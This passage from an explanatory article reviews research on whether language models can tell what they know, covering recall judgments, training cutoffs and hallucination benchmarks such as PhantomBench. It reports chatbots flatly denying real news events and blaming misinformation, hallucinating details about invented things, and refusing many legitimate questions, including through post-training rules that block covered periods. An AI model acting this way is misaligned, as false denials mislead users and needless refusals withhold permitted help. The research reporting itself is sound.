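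Like the earlier experiments on Gemma 2, this shows that familiarity *can* control refusals. It is weaker evidence that familiarity normally does, because Brzezinka found and tested the direction on the same athletes, and steered at every token the model wrote.

Gemma's unsteered behaviour suggests that its refusals depend on more than familiarity. Among obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity score barely predicted which ones the model would refuse to describe (about 0.6), whereas activations in later layers predicted this very well (0.96 to 0.98). The model also refused 52 to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about real cities. Post-training may have made it more likely to refuse biographical questions in particular.

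### From names to questions

Some researchers have tried to predict directly whether a model can answer a given question, rather than relying on whether the name is familiar. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share were correct. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know".

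On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the largest model usually got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.86. It also depended on information in the prompt, rising from 18% to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article came before a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. Without further training, it worked well on arithmetic (AUROC 0.93) but poorly on story completion (0.61).

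P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, could simply measure how hard a question is for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of the same size trained on different text. Model A's P(IK) averaged 0.46 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.41 on questions that only B answered correctly. Model B's averaged 0.41 on the first set and 0.48 on the second. P(IK) therefore partly reflects each model's own knowledge, but the differences are so small that general difficulty must account for much of it.

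A model can also be unsure of the next word because several words would fit. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one right continuation, with "Vänern is", which has several. The researchers treated a small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge wherever a much larger model was confident. Probes on the small model's activations predicted the larger model's confidence with an AUROC above 0.9, and probes trained on Wikipedia articles still scored above 0.8 on computer code. So a model's activations can indicate that there is a fact to be known even when the model doesn't know it. The method can't identify facts that the larger model doesn't know either.

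### A score for whether the model can answer

Kadavath and colleagues tested models whose knowledge stayed fixed. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked what happens to such judgments when a model learns something new. Their prompt asks the model "Can you answer this question correctly?", and their score is

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

Here P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, J is 0.75. Fu and colleagues treat any J above 0.5 as a judgment that the model can answer, and then check whether its answer is right.

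A model's judgment of whether it can answer a question can be wrong in two ways. In an illusion, the model judges that it can answer but gets the question wrong. In an omission, it judges that it can't answer, although its answer would have been right. On 1,000 trivia questions, the open model Qwen2.5-7B had illusions on 68% of the questions it got wrong and omissions on 12% of those it got right.

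Either error could make a lack-of-knowledge inference go wrong. In an illusion, the model misses a gap in its knowledge that should have counted against a claim. In an omission, it wrongly concludes that it doesn't know a fact, and could then deny something true if it also expected to know that fact. J, like a person's feeling of knowing, does not measure that expectation.

### Where the judgment forms

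Fu and colleagues used causal tracing to find where in the network this judgment forms. They corrupted the model's activations for the subject of a question, which disrupts the yes-or-no judgment. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and measured how far the judgment recovered. In Qwen2.5-7B, it recovered most when they restored layer 20 or 21 of 28, across six versions of the prompt. In Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the effect was likewise strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network.

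Earlier researchers used causal tracing to locate the recall of facts about a third of the way through the model's layers. Together, the results suggest that a model first retrieves what it can and then judges whether it can answer. But the earlier work used different models, and a model might settle on "yes" or "no" in its later layers whatever the question. A separate check supports the division between retrieval and judgment more directly, because training Qwen2.5-7B on facts changed mostly its early and middle layers, while training it on yes-or-no judgments changed mostly the late ones.

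### Learning facts without updating the judgment

If recall and judgment are partly separate, training could improve one without improving the other. Fu and colleagues taught new trivia answers to six Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. All seven became more accurate, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC of J fell in six. Qwen2.5-3B had the largest fall, from 0.74 to 0.52, which is close to guessing.

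AUROC fell in six of the seven models, but five of the falls were small, between 0.016 and 0.042, and two of those five models had started near chance. Heavier training reduced AUROC more. After five passes through 5,000 questions, the AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B's J on new questions fell from 0.69 to 0.52, and the model judged almost every question answerable. Repeat runs with slightly different settings averaged 0.63, a smaller but still clear fall.

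After the training, the model's accuracy rose from 68% to 87% on the questions it had studied but fell from 67% to 55% on new ones. Its J was therefore most inflated when its answers to new questions had become less reliable.

### Training the judgment to keep up

Fu and colleagues devised a three-stage method to teach facts and keep J accurate:

1. **Correct the model's own answers.** The model writes answers to each question, and a program replaces only the wrong part. If the model names Charlotte Brontë as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, the program puts in Jane Austen, and training adjusts the weights only on those words. The researchers save snapshots of the model along the way.
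2. **Train the judgment on every snapshot.** A separate set of added weights learns to predict whether each snapshot can answer each question. The right judgment may be "no" for an early snapshot and "yes" for a later one, so memorising a verdict for each question doesn't work.
3. **Reward the judgment and the answer together.** The model writes some reasoning, judges whether it can answer, and then answers or explains why it can't. A right answer after a correct "yes" earns 2 points, and a good explanation after a correct "no" earns 0.5. Declining a question it could have answered costs 1 point, and answering wrongly when it should have declined costs 2.

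The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 trivia questions that it had not studied.

| Stage | Correct answers | AUROC of J | Illusions | Omissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 67% | 0.69 | 68% | 12% |
| Corrected answers | 68% | 0.60 | 60% | 28% |
| Judgment trained on snapshots | 70% | 0.77 | 48% | 19% |
| Rewards | 69% | 0.81 | 43% | 18% |

By the end, J was more accurate than before the model learned any new facts, and the model could answer 96% of the questions it had studied. Most of J's improvement came from the second stage. But an existing method for training a model's confidence reached the same AUROC, 0.81, on a model that had learned no new facts, although that model answered fewer questions correctly. The three stages are therefore mainly useful when a model's knowledge is changing.

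The judgment also needs retraining after each change. In another experiment, where the model learned three batches of questions in turn, illusions rose from 46% to 75% by the third batch when the researchers left the judgment unchanged after the first, but fell to 20% when they retrained it each time. The approach may not work on every model. Training the older Llama 2 models directly on yes-or-no judgments left their AUROC at 0.50, even though they could learn the answers.

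### The cues behind the score

Koriat argued that people judge whether they know an answer partly by how much comes to mind, whether or not it is correct. Something similar happens with the trained Qwen2.5-7B. Fu and colleagues collected 1,149 questions on which all 16 of the model's sampled answers were wrong. J averaged 0.41 when those answers varied widely, and 0.81 on the 31 questions where the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time.

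People also feel more confident about a question when its words are familiar. To test this, the researchers put short texts in front of 1,460 questions.

| Text before the question | Average J | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 41% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42% |
| Related words | 0.67 | 48% |
| False sentences on the topic | 0.77 | 40% |

False sentences raised the model's confidence and slightly lowered its accuracy. The drop after unrelated words has no obvious human parallel. The model could still answer as many questions, so J may simply be sensitive to odd prompts.

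Useful information can also improve the judgment. On 440 mathematics problems, the AUROC of J rose from 0.60 when the model was given only the problem to 0.91 after it had also written out its full reasoning.

These similarities don't show that models and people reach their judgments in the same way. Fu and colleagues took inspiration from Koriat but don't claim that the model's process is human-like. Their training rewards a model for judging correctly, however it does so. They also didn't run the cue tests on an untrained model, so they can't say whether the training created this sensitivity. Results elsewhere are mixed. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes studies in which GPT models largely failed to predict what they would later remember.

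### "No record of ever learning them"

The novelist Robin Sloan (2025), in *Knowledge and memory*, argues that people's knowledge carries some trace of how they came by it, which models lack. A guess feels different to a person because it has no such trace. When Sloan asked Claude how to do something with a library for the programming language Ruby, it invented three methods (named commands) in a row. Sloan would have guessed the same names if forced to, but did not because he found "no record of ever learning them". He compares a model's weights to DNA, which is inherited rather than remembered, and expects hallucination to remain a problem until a new kind of model "lives" in the world.

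Sloan's reasoning is close to a lack-of-knowledge inference, since a programmer who had learned a method would expect some trace of it. But people don't need to remember learning something to judge that they know it. Few can say when they learned that Paris is the capital of France, for example. Sloan accepts that the trace doesn't have to include a time and place.

Training leaves traces in a model too. Its activations differ reliably between Lewandowski's name and an invented one, even though it has no memory of reading about him. If a "record" is any lasting sign of earlier exposure to something, even the smallest Bielik model has one for famous names.

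That doesn't help much with the Ruby methods. Claude presumably knew the library well, and the invented methods had the sort of names a programmer would expect. To avoid the mistake, it would have needed a sign that a particular method was missing from a familiar library, and the evidence for signals that specific is much weaker. Brzezinka's probes were inconsistent at predicting which famous athletes a model would describe correctly, and P(IK) was only slightly higher for the questions that a particular model could answer.

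Fu and colleagues improved J using only trivia questions and the model's own answers, which suggests that a model doesn't need experience of the world to get better at judging whether it can answer a question. But their trained model still judged that it could answer 43% of the new questions it got wrong.

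## Whether models judge that they should have known

A model that notices a gap in its knowledge can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. To reject the claim about the prime minister's medal but abstain on the one about the deputy mayor's, the model also needs some estimate of h, the chance that it would recall the fact if it were true. That chance depends on how memorable the fact would be, how much the model has learned about the subject, and whether the event happened before its training data ended. Researchers have studied dates in some detail but have hardly studied memorability.

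### How memorable the fact would be

People outside a model can roughly estimate what it knows. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) describes earlier work by Mallen and colleagues, who used Wikipedia page views to estimate the probability that a model knows a fact. But page views measure how famous the subject is, and memorability also depends on what happened. A prime minister's page views would be the same for a claim about an Olympic medal as for one about a sprained wrist, although the medal would be more memorable.

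No published study appears to have compared memorable and forgettable claims that are equally plausible to test whether a language model considers how likely it would be to know each claim if it were true.

Without such a study, a model's denials are hard to interpret, because some models tend to answer "no" when they know too little to answer. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) found this tendency in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, after sorting yes-or-no questions by whether a model had correct, incorrect or insufficient knowledge. A model with this tendency would deny both the prime minister's medal and the deputy mayor's. Song and colleagues also found that the format of the prompt influenced the answers more than the meaning of the negative response did, so the same model might stop denying things if the question were asked differently.

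A model that lacks the relevant knowledge doesn't always default to "no". *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports an experiment in which models judged claims true or false from their own knowledge, with names either included or replaced by placeholders. GPT-2-XL's training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims' outcomes, so it could have known almost none of them. Replacing the names still made it lean towards "True". The researchers considered whether removing names simply pushes each model towards its own default, which would be "True" for GPT-2 and "False" for the newer Qwen model they tested. Interpreting a model's denials therefore requires measuring its default first.

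### How much a model knows about a subject

*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell how much they have learned about a topic.

They invented thousands of diarists and gave each one between one and eight diary entries containing details such as the time of day. They trained models on all the entries, each as a separate document, and on example responses to requests for all of a person's entries in order. Then they made the same request about diarists for whom the models had seen the entries but no example response. An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced every entry without mistakes and added none.

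Small models recalled a seemingly random number of entries. Larger ones recalled the right number more often, but the size at which this improvement began depended on the model family. After training on 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million parameters answered 92% of requests correctly, compared with 22% for a Pythia model with 70 million and 13% for the smallest Flan-T5. The Flan-T5 models started to improve only at 783 million parameters, and only with the two largest sets of diarists.

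Besides size, pretraining and the arrangement of the data also affected the results. The small Pythia model did better (46%) when the researchers trained it from random weights instead of its pretrained ones. All the models did much better when a person's entries were together in one document. This suggests that models may do worse on real subjects, because what a model learns about Canadian prime ministers, for example, comes from a huge number of separate texts.

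Prato and colleagues' results support the claim that sufficiently large models can list what they have learned about a topic and stop when they reach the end. The researchers go further and conclude that these models know how much they know about the topic. But a model could list everything without any estimate of the total, just as someone can recite the alphabet without knowing that it has 26 letters. When the researchers started an answer with the second entry, the models carried on with the third and fourth, which suggests that each entry prompts the next.

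Even an accurate total would not be enough to estimate h, because h depends on what share of the subject the model has learned. A model that has seen all four of Tom's entries and a model that has seen four out of four hundred would both recite four entries. In this experiment the training data always contained the complete diary, so the models never had to tell a complete record from a partial one. Researchers could test whether models can do so by leaving some entries out of the training data. A model that had seen only Tom's entries 1, 2 and 5 would have good reason to suspect that it had missed two.

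The largest models in the study had about 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the researchers had to train them on the diaries so many times that the models overfitted to the task. Prato and colleagues leave open whether a model can gauge how much it knows about topics it saw in pretraining, or about anything as broad as a field of expertise.

### What year it is

To handle the claim about last month's medal, a model needs both the date its training data ended and the date of the user's question. If it treats the end of its data as the present, it will place "last month" within the period its data covers and overestimate h.

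Van Adrichem and colleagues had used verb tense and direct questions to estimate which year models treat as current. They also tested whether a developer can update that year by stating the year in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. They trained a small OLMo 2 model to use such a prompt, then tested it with each year from 1900 to 2250. When asked for the year, the model gave the stated one for 94.6% of these years, but its verbs changed tense at the stated year for only 1.7% of them.

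Some bigger models had a smaller mismatch, though it was still large. Qwen3.5-27B always gave the stated year when asked for it, but its verb tense matched that year 53% of the time. Editing the model's weights could shift either the stated year or the verbs, but no single edit shifted both.

It isn't clear which of these a model relies on when it judges whether it should have heard of something. A model might correctly answer that it is December 2026 and still treat an event from November as something it would know about. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test this.

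They found that models are poor at placing events in time when the prompt doesn't mention a year. They gave four OLMo 2 models 29 openings that named events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Although their training data ended in 2023, the models preferred the past tense even for events that were still to come. This may be partly because sentences beginning "During the…" usually describe something that has already happened. Still, a model that recognises 2026 as later than its training data may not do the same for an event from that year when the prompt leaves out the date.

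The same four models did no better when the researchers asked about the most recent winner or host of something. They asked about 18 such facts, including the last Summer Olympics and the last Nobel Peace Prize, and worded each question three ways. The table shows the share of responses of each kind. An answer counted as current if it was right for 2023.

| Response | Base models | Fine-tuned models |
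| --- | --- | --- |
| Current answer | 4% | 25% |
| Real but older answer | 81% | 16% |
| Hallucination | 15% | 5% |
| Refusal | 0% | 54% |

The experiment can't show whether the fine-tuned models refused because they had judged that their information was out of date. The 54% could reflect good judgment, since someone whose information stops in 2023 can't be sure who won a prize most recently, but the best response would be to give the latest winner the model knows of and the date of that information. The base models had the same pretraining and never refused, so fine-tuning evidently made the models more cautious about questions of this sort.

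Models can also be too quick to conclude that they couldn't know something. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite a post by the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Google's Nano Banana for key events of December 2024. The model treated that month as the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. For major events in December 2024, h should have been high, but the model responded as if h were zero.

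### Refusals after the cutoff

Chat models decline to answer more often when a question concerns events after their training data ends. Pęzik and colleagues used dated news questions to find where each model's accuracy dropped, and they also counted refusals. They instructed the models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. The table compares refusals before a model's first drop in accuracy with refusals after its last.

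| Model | Refusals before the first drop | Refusals after the last drop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.7% | 95.1% |
| Grok-4 | 6.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 12.6% |

These models are all from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly every question about the later period, while GPT-OSS-120B attempted about two-thirds of them, with little success.

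A model could produce the pattern in this table without considering dates, by declining whenever it recalls nothing. It had learned nothing about the later events, so it might have declined just as it should for an obscure event from ten years earlier. Alternatively, it might have learned a rule in post-training to decline anything dated after a certain month. Pęzik and colleagues point out that such a rule can make a model refuse questions about a period that its training data covers.

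The questions also gave models little opportunity to deny that something had happened. One asked who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, which presupposes that somebody was. Asking whether anyone was shot there would better test how a model interprets its own ignorance, because a model that overestimated h could answer that nobody was.

### ChatGPT and the capture of Maduro

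Something very like that happened after US forces raided Caracas on 3 January 2026 and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes more of the reply in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, including a passage that attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. The search engine Perplexity gave a similar denial. According to Marcus, Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake.

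This is a real example of the last-month claim. The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a training cutoff of September 2024, so its weights could not contain a record of the raid. That means h was zero, and the absence of a record was no evidence against the claim.

ChatGPT might still have had a reason to doubt it, since countries very rarely capture each other's presidents. Suppose the odds of it happening in a given month were 1 to 999. A model should then consider the claim unlikely, but it should also take into account that somebody is asking. If people are 500 times more likely to ask about such a capture when it has just happened, the odds that it happened rise to about 1 to 2. With the penalties used earlier for wrong answers and abstentions, the model should abstain or, better still, search the web.

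Perplexity's wording is revealing. It told Barrett that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records", which is an argument from missing evidence. The argument would have been good if Perplexity had just checked the day's news and found nothing. Its reply gave Maduro's status "as of late 2025", so the information behind it apparently predated the raid. (A model's explanation doesn't always match what caused its answer, so the denial could have had another source.)

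Marcus blames the underlying technology, arguing that language models on their own cannot know about events after their training. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagrees in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), published by the Columbia Journalism Review. The center reports that when it put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Its developers are unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the center concludes that the fault lay in deciding when to search.

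The center explains that chatbots don't search for every query because searching is slow and expensive. An automated system uses the question and its context to determine whether to search, and companies don't disclose how these systems work. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so may have devoted less computation to it.

The two explanations are compatible, because a chatbot has most reason to search when its training data could not contain the answer, so a poor estimate of h can cause a poor decision about searching. ChatGPT had improved by 5 January, but its developers may not have fixed that general problem. Marcus found a correct answer within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched this one case.

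A failure to search also doesn't explain why ChatGPT denied the event. Without search results, it could have replied that it had no information from after September 2024. The Tow Center is right that users shouldn't have to guess whether a chatbot has searched, but even a chatbot that searched more reliably would need to respond sensibly when a search failed or found nothing.

Chatbots had made the same mistake before. The Washington Post's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots* (2024) reports that hours after a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024, ChatGPT responded that rumours of an assassination attempt were misinformation. Perplexity answered that there were no reports of anyone being shot, though it also gave accurate information about the incident. Meta AI came much closer to abstaining, responding that it had nothing recent or credible on the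 subject.

Meta AI's cautious answer about the shooting may have come from its restrictions on political news rather than from a better estimate of h. The Washington Post found that these restrictions were the tightest of any chatbot it tested. When asked who Trump's running mate was, Meta AI produced the right name and then deleted it.

### Asking a model for the basis of its answer

Another way to study this judgment is to ask a model why it accepts or rejects a claim. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this as a preliminary step in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They wanted to teach models to recognise the persuasive tricks used in misinformation, which required false claims that a model could not check against its own knowledge.

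They questioned GPT-4o-mini, whose training data ends in October 2023, in two stages. They began with 20 news topics, all involving developments after that date, and asked when each one happened, whether the model had reliable knowledge of it and what specific facts it could recall. For eight topics, including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, the model placed the event after its cutoff and reported no reliable knowledge. For the other 12, many of which recur from year to year, it reported reliable knowledge from before the cutoff.

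The researchers then gave the model 800 false claims about the eight remaining topics. It had to label each claim true, false or uncertain, and choose one of four reasons for its label.

| Stated basis | Claims |
| --- | --- |
| No reliable basis | 398 |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 |
| Recall of specific facts | 1 |

The model's average confidence was 2.3 out of 5 when it reported no basis and 4.4 when it cited general knowledge. Its later ratings of how believable claims were, on a scale from 1 to 7, also fit these reports. True claims averaged 4.0, false claims for which it had reported no basis averaged 3.8, and false claims it had rejected on general knowledge averaged about 2.8. GPT-4o-mini therefore gave middling ratings to claims it knew nothing about, which is reasonable for events after its cutoff. However, the ratings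 are an imperfect measure of its own judgment because the researchers had told it to answer as various simulated American adults.

None of the four options was "I would have heard about it", so a model that rejected a claim for that reason would have had to describe its reasoning as something else. For example, the researchers count it as general knowledge that the World Economic Forum does not implant microchips in people. A model might reject the claim that it does because it has read articles debunking the story, which would be a refutation. Or it might never have read of the forum doing this, and reject the claim because such a thing would have been famous.

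The researchers repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose training data runs to January 2025 and includes the events of 2024. For this model, h was well above zero for a prominent claim about the Olympics. If it made lack-of-knowledge inferences, it should have had grounds to reject many false claims that GPT-4o-mini could not judge. Yet it reported having no basis for judging 105 of the 240 claims in the main experiment, compared with 108 for GPT-4o-mini.

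Guo and colleagues find the similar numbers unsurprising, since nobody had published the invented claims and a model could know an event well without having read anything about them. A lack-of-knowledge inference would be useful in exactly that situation. Gemini rated these claims higher on average than GPT-4o-mini did (4.4 against 3.8), so there is no obvious sign that it treated their absence from its knowledge as evidence against them. But Gemini also rated the true claims higher (5.3 against 4.0), and the two models may use the scale differently. Many of the claims may also have been about details too minor for their absence to mean much.

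### A proposed test

An experiment modelled on Gentner and Collins's could distinguish the inference from a habit of answering "no", but nobody appears to have run it.

A test would vary how memorable the fact is, how well the training data covers the subject, and whether the event came before the training cutoff. Two levels of each factor would give eight kinds of claim. The claims must all be equally plausible, so a claim that a prime minister won a medal is too improbable to use.

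Rain would work better. Many reports would mention heavy rain during the opening ceremony of a Summer Olympics, but few would mention it during a practice session the day before. Press coverage doesn't affect the weather, so rain is about equally likely at both events if they are in the same city at the same time of day. A small regional games could serve as the subject with little coverage. Researchers could add other outdoor events, such as inaugurations, cup finals and royal weddings, each paired with its rehearsal or training session. They could use weather records to find the right answers and to choose places with similar chances of rain.

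Suppose it rains on one in five such occasions and the model never falsely remembers rain. The table shows the probability that it rained given that the model recalls nothing, calculated with the earlier formula and made-up values of h. The last column assumes the same penalties as before.

| Occasion | h | Probability of rain after a blank | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympic ceremony, before the cutoff | 0.9 | 2.4% | Denial |
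| Olympic practice, before the cutoff | 0.1 | 18.4% | Abstention |
| Regional ceremony, before the cutoff | 0.3 | 14.9% | Abstention |
| Regional practice, before the cutoff | 0.01 | 19.8% | Abstention |
| Any of the four, after the cutoff | 0 | 20% | Abstention |

Only one of the eight kinds of claim justifies a denial. Researchers should also ask for a probability, since a model might make the inference correctly, giving 15% for one claim and 20% for another, but abstain on both.

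They could measure h in the real experiment by asking about occasions when it did rain and counting how often the model recalled the rain. If it did so for 45 of 50 rainy Olympic-scale ceremonies, h would be about 0.9 for that group. They could then test the inference on the dry occasions.

For the dry occasions, a model might remember that an evening was clear rather than infer it from not having heard about rain. Asking it to describe the weather wouldn't distinguish the two, since it could answer "clear" either way. With an open model such as OLMo 2, researchers could search the training text and keep only the occasions for which no document mentions the weather.

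For claims about the period after the cutoff, it is safest to use events that happened after the model's release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff, but an open model's weights can't contain anything from after their release. Every question should include the full date, because models are poor at dating events from their names alone. Researchers should also state today's date and the model's cutoff in half of the prompts. A model that denied last month's rain only when the prompt left these out would be mistaken about the date, while one that denied it either way would be failing to use the date.

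The claims after the cutoff also show any remaining difference in plausibility. Suppose a model denies rain at 80% of ceremonies and 30% of practice sessions before the cutoff, a difference of 50 points. If it denies rain at 40% of ceremonies and 30% of practice sessions after the cutoff, 10 of those points are unrelated to what it could have learned. The model may simply associate ceremonies with good weather. The other 40 points are a better estimate of how much memorability affects its use of missing knowledge.

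Finally, researchers should ask each question in two opposite forms. A model that infers from its lack of knowledge that it didn't rain should answer "no" to "Did it rain during the ceremony?" and "yes" to "Did it stay dry during the ceremony?" A model biased towards "no" would answer "no" to both. The table lists the main possible patterns.

| Pattern of answers | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
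| Denies rain mainly at well-covered ceremonies before the cutoff, however the question is worded | Lack-of-knowledge inference |
| Answers "no" to everything, including whether it stayed dry | Bias towards "no" |
| Abstains on everything | Notices gaps, or is generally cautious, but doesn't weigh them |
| Denies rain at well-covered ceremonies both before and after the cutoff, even when told the dates | Considers memorability but ignores the cutoff, or associates ceremonies with dry weather |
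| Denies rain at anything connected with a famous event | Responds to the familiar name |

The pattern in the first row would be good evidence, but a model could also produce it if post-training had taught it to deny odd claims about famous occasions and decline questions about recent dates. The measured values of h help rule this out. Some famous ceremonies get far more coverage than others, so a model that draws on its own knowledge should deny rain more confidently for ceremonies where it reliably recalls such details. Two models trained on different text should also differ in which claims they deny, each in line with its own measured h. Researchers could control h more tightly by training a model on invented facts and setting how often each appears.

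## How models answer questions about things that do not exist

Many researchers test models by asking about things that don't exist. A model has nothing to recall about an invented battle, so a grader doesn't need an answer key and can treat any details the model gives as made up.

### Denial, abstention and hallucination

No Battle for Wagner ever took place. If a user asks where it happened, a model could respond that there was no such battle (denial), that it doesn't know of one (abstention), or that it happened in Bavaria in 1945 (hallucination). Hallucination is always a bad answer. Whether denial or abstention is better depends on h, the chance that the model would recall the battle if it were real.

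Suppose half the names users ask about are real, and the model never falsely recalls an invented one. If it recalls 95% of real battles, a battle it doesn't recall has about a 5% chance of being real. If it recalls only 10% of real small film festivals, a festival it doesn't recall, such as the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, has about a 47% chance of being real. With the penalties used earlier, the model should say the battle doesn't exist and abstain on the festival, even though researchers invented both names.

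Benchmarks often give the same score to a response saying that the model has no information about something and a response saying that the thing does not exist. Their designers mainly want to catch made-up answers, and neither response gives the user false details. Many responses also combine the two, for example by saying that the model has no information about a battle and that the battle may not have happened, which makes them hard to sort.

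The shared score does not show whether a denial was justified. A model that denied the existence of anything unfamiliar would get full marks on a test containing only invented names, but it would also deny the existence of a real festival it had never read about.

### How PhantomBench invents things

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a test of this kind with 62,411 invented names made from 17 collections of real ones.

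About 37,000 of the names are technical terms, mostly medical. To make them, a program joined parts of different words, turning "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with these blends or with existing words, so "nuclear chemistry" could become "entermolecule chemistry". The other 25,500 or so are names of events, creative works and places. For these, the program took phrases that recur in real names, such as "Battle for", and added rarer words, such as "Wagner".

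Jung and Gonen then searched for each name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, books and other text. They tried four capitalization patterns and discarded any name with an exact match.

This check is itself a lack-of-knowledge inference. It works well for a major battle, which would have left many matches, but less well for smaller events on the list, such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike". It can also miss real things that are newer than Dolma, which stops in 2023, or whose names appear with the words in a different order. The list treats "Ava Tropical depression" as nonexistent, but a Pacific hurricane called Ava began as a tropical depression in 1973, so a grader could mark a model as hallucinating for describing that storm.

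Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some of the invented names may refer to real things. A few such mistakes would hardly change a hallucination rate of 30%, though they could matter for a model that scores close to zero. Some of the names are also unconvincing. Two people rated a sample of the invented events, works and places 2.6 out of 5 for how specific they seemed, compared with 3.6 for rare real ones. A name like "Hama Battle of Fort" may be easier for a model to reject than a more convincing fake.

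### What the models did

Jung and Gonen asked six widely used open models four kinds of question about every name: whether the thing existed, what it meant or was, when it originated or took place, and where. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified a response as abstaining if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out a problem with the question, asked for context or answered a corrected question. Any other response counted as a hallucination. The table shows the hallucination rates.

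| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
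| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

The newer Gemma did far worse than the older one. Jung and Gonen tested 15 more models on smaller sets of names and found that larger models weren't always better either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 made up meanings for 51% of the invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8-billion version. Qwen 3 mostly improved with size up to 14 billion parameters, then got worse at 32 billion.

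Training on a specialist subject had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, hallucinated about 47% of the time on invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But a medical version of Mistral hallucinated more often than the original (76% against 67%), as did a legal version on invented legal terms (90% against 64%).

A model that considered h should reject invented historical events more readily than invented festivals, because history books would probably mention a real event. The results show no such pattern. When asked directly whether the thing existed, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 12% of the historical events but only 2% of the festivals. Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 also accepted more historical events, while the other three models accepted more festivals. The test is rough because Jung and Gonen did not match the event and festival names for plausibility.

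Jung and Gonen also read 64 of the abstentions and found that 11 contained false information about related things. For example, when they asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B responded that no well-documented event had that name, but then described an apparently made-up derailment near Atlanta's airport.

### When the question assumes the thing exists

The six models hallucinated about twice as often when asked what an invented thing was as when asked whether it existed. The difference was much larger for GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At its low reasoning setting, it accepted only 5% of the invented events, works and places when asked whether they existed, but failed to abstain 80% of the time when asked where they were.

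The question "Where did the Battle for Wagner take place?" presupposes that the battle happened. Such wording influences people too, as in Strack and Bless's question about the hammer.

As with the question about Maduro's capture, being asked about the battle is some evidence that it happened. Suppose the wording of the question raises the prior probability that the battle was real from 50% to 90%. If h is 0.95, a model that recalls nothing should now give the battle a 31% chance of being real, instead of 5%. With the earlier penalties, it should abstain instead of denying that the battle happened. It still doesn't know where the battle was, so it shouldn't make up a location.

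Presupposition doesn't explain all the differences in the table. Questions about when and where something happened also assume that it exists, but they produced fewer hallucinations than questions about what something was. Llama 3.1 8B made up dates for 1.4% of the names, although it accepted 10% of them as real when asked directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29% of the invented events, works and places as real when asked whether they existed, about as many as when asked what they were.

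One likely reason is that a model can often guess a name's meaning from its parts. "Levamisole dermatitis" is on the list of invented terms, but levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so the phrase has an obvious meaning. Jung and Gonen similarly suggest that questions with a wide range of plausible answers lead to more hallucinations than those that call for a date or place.

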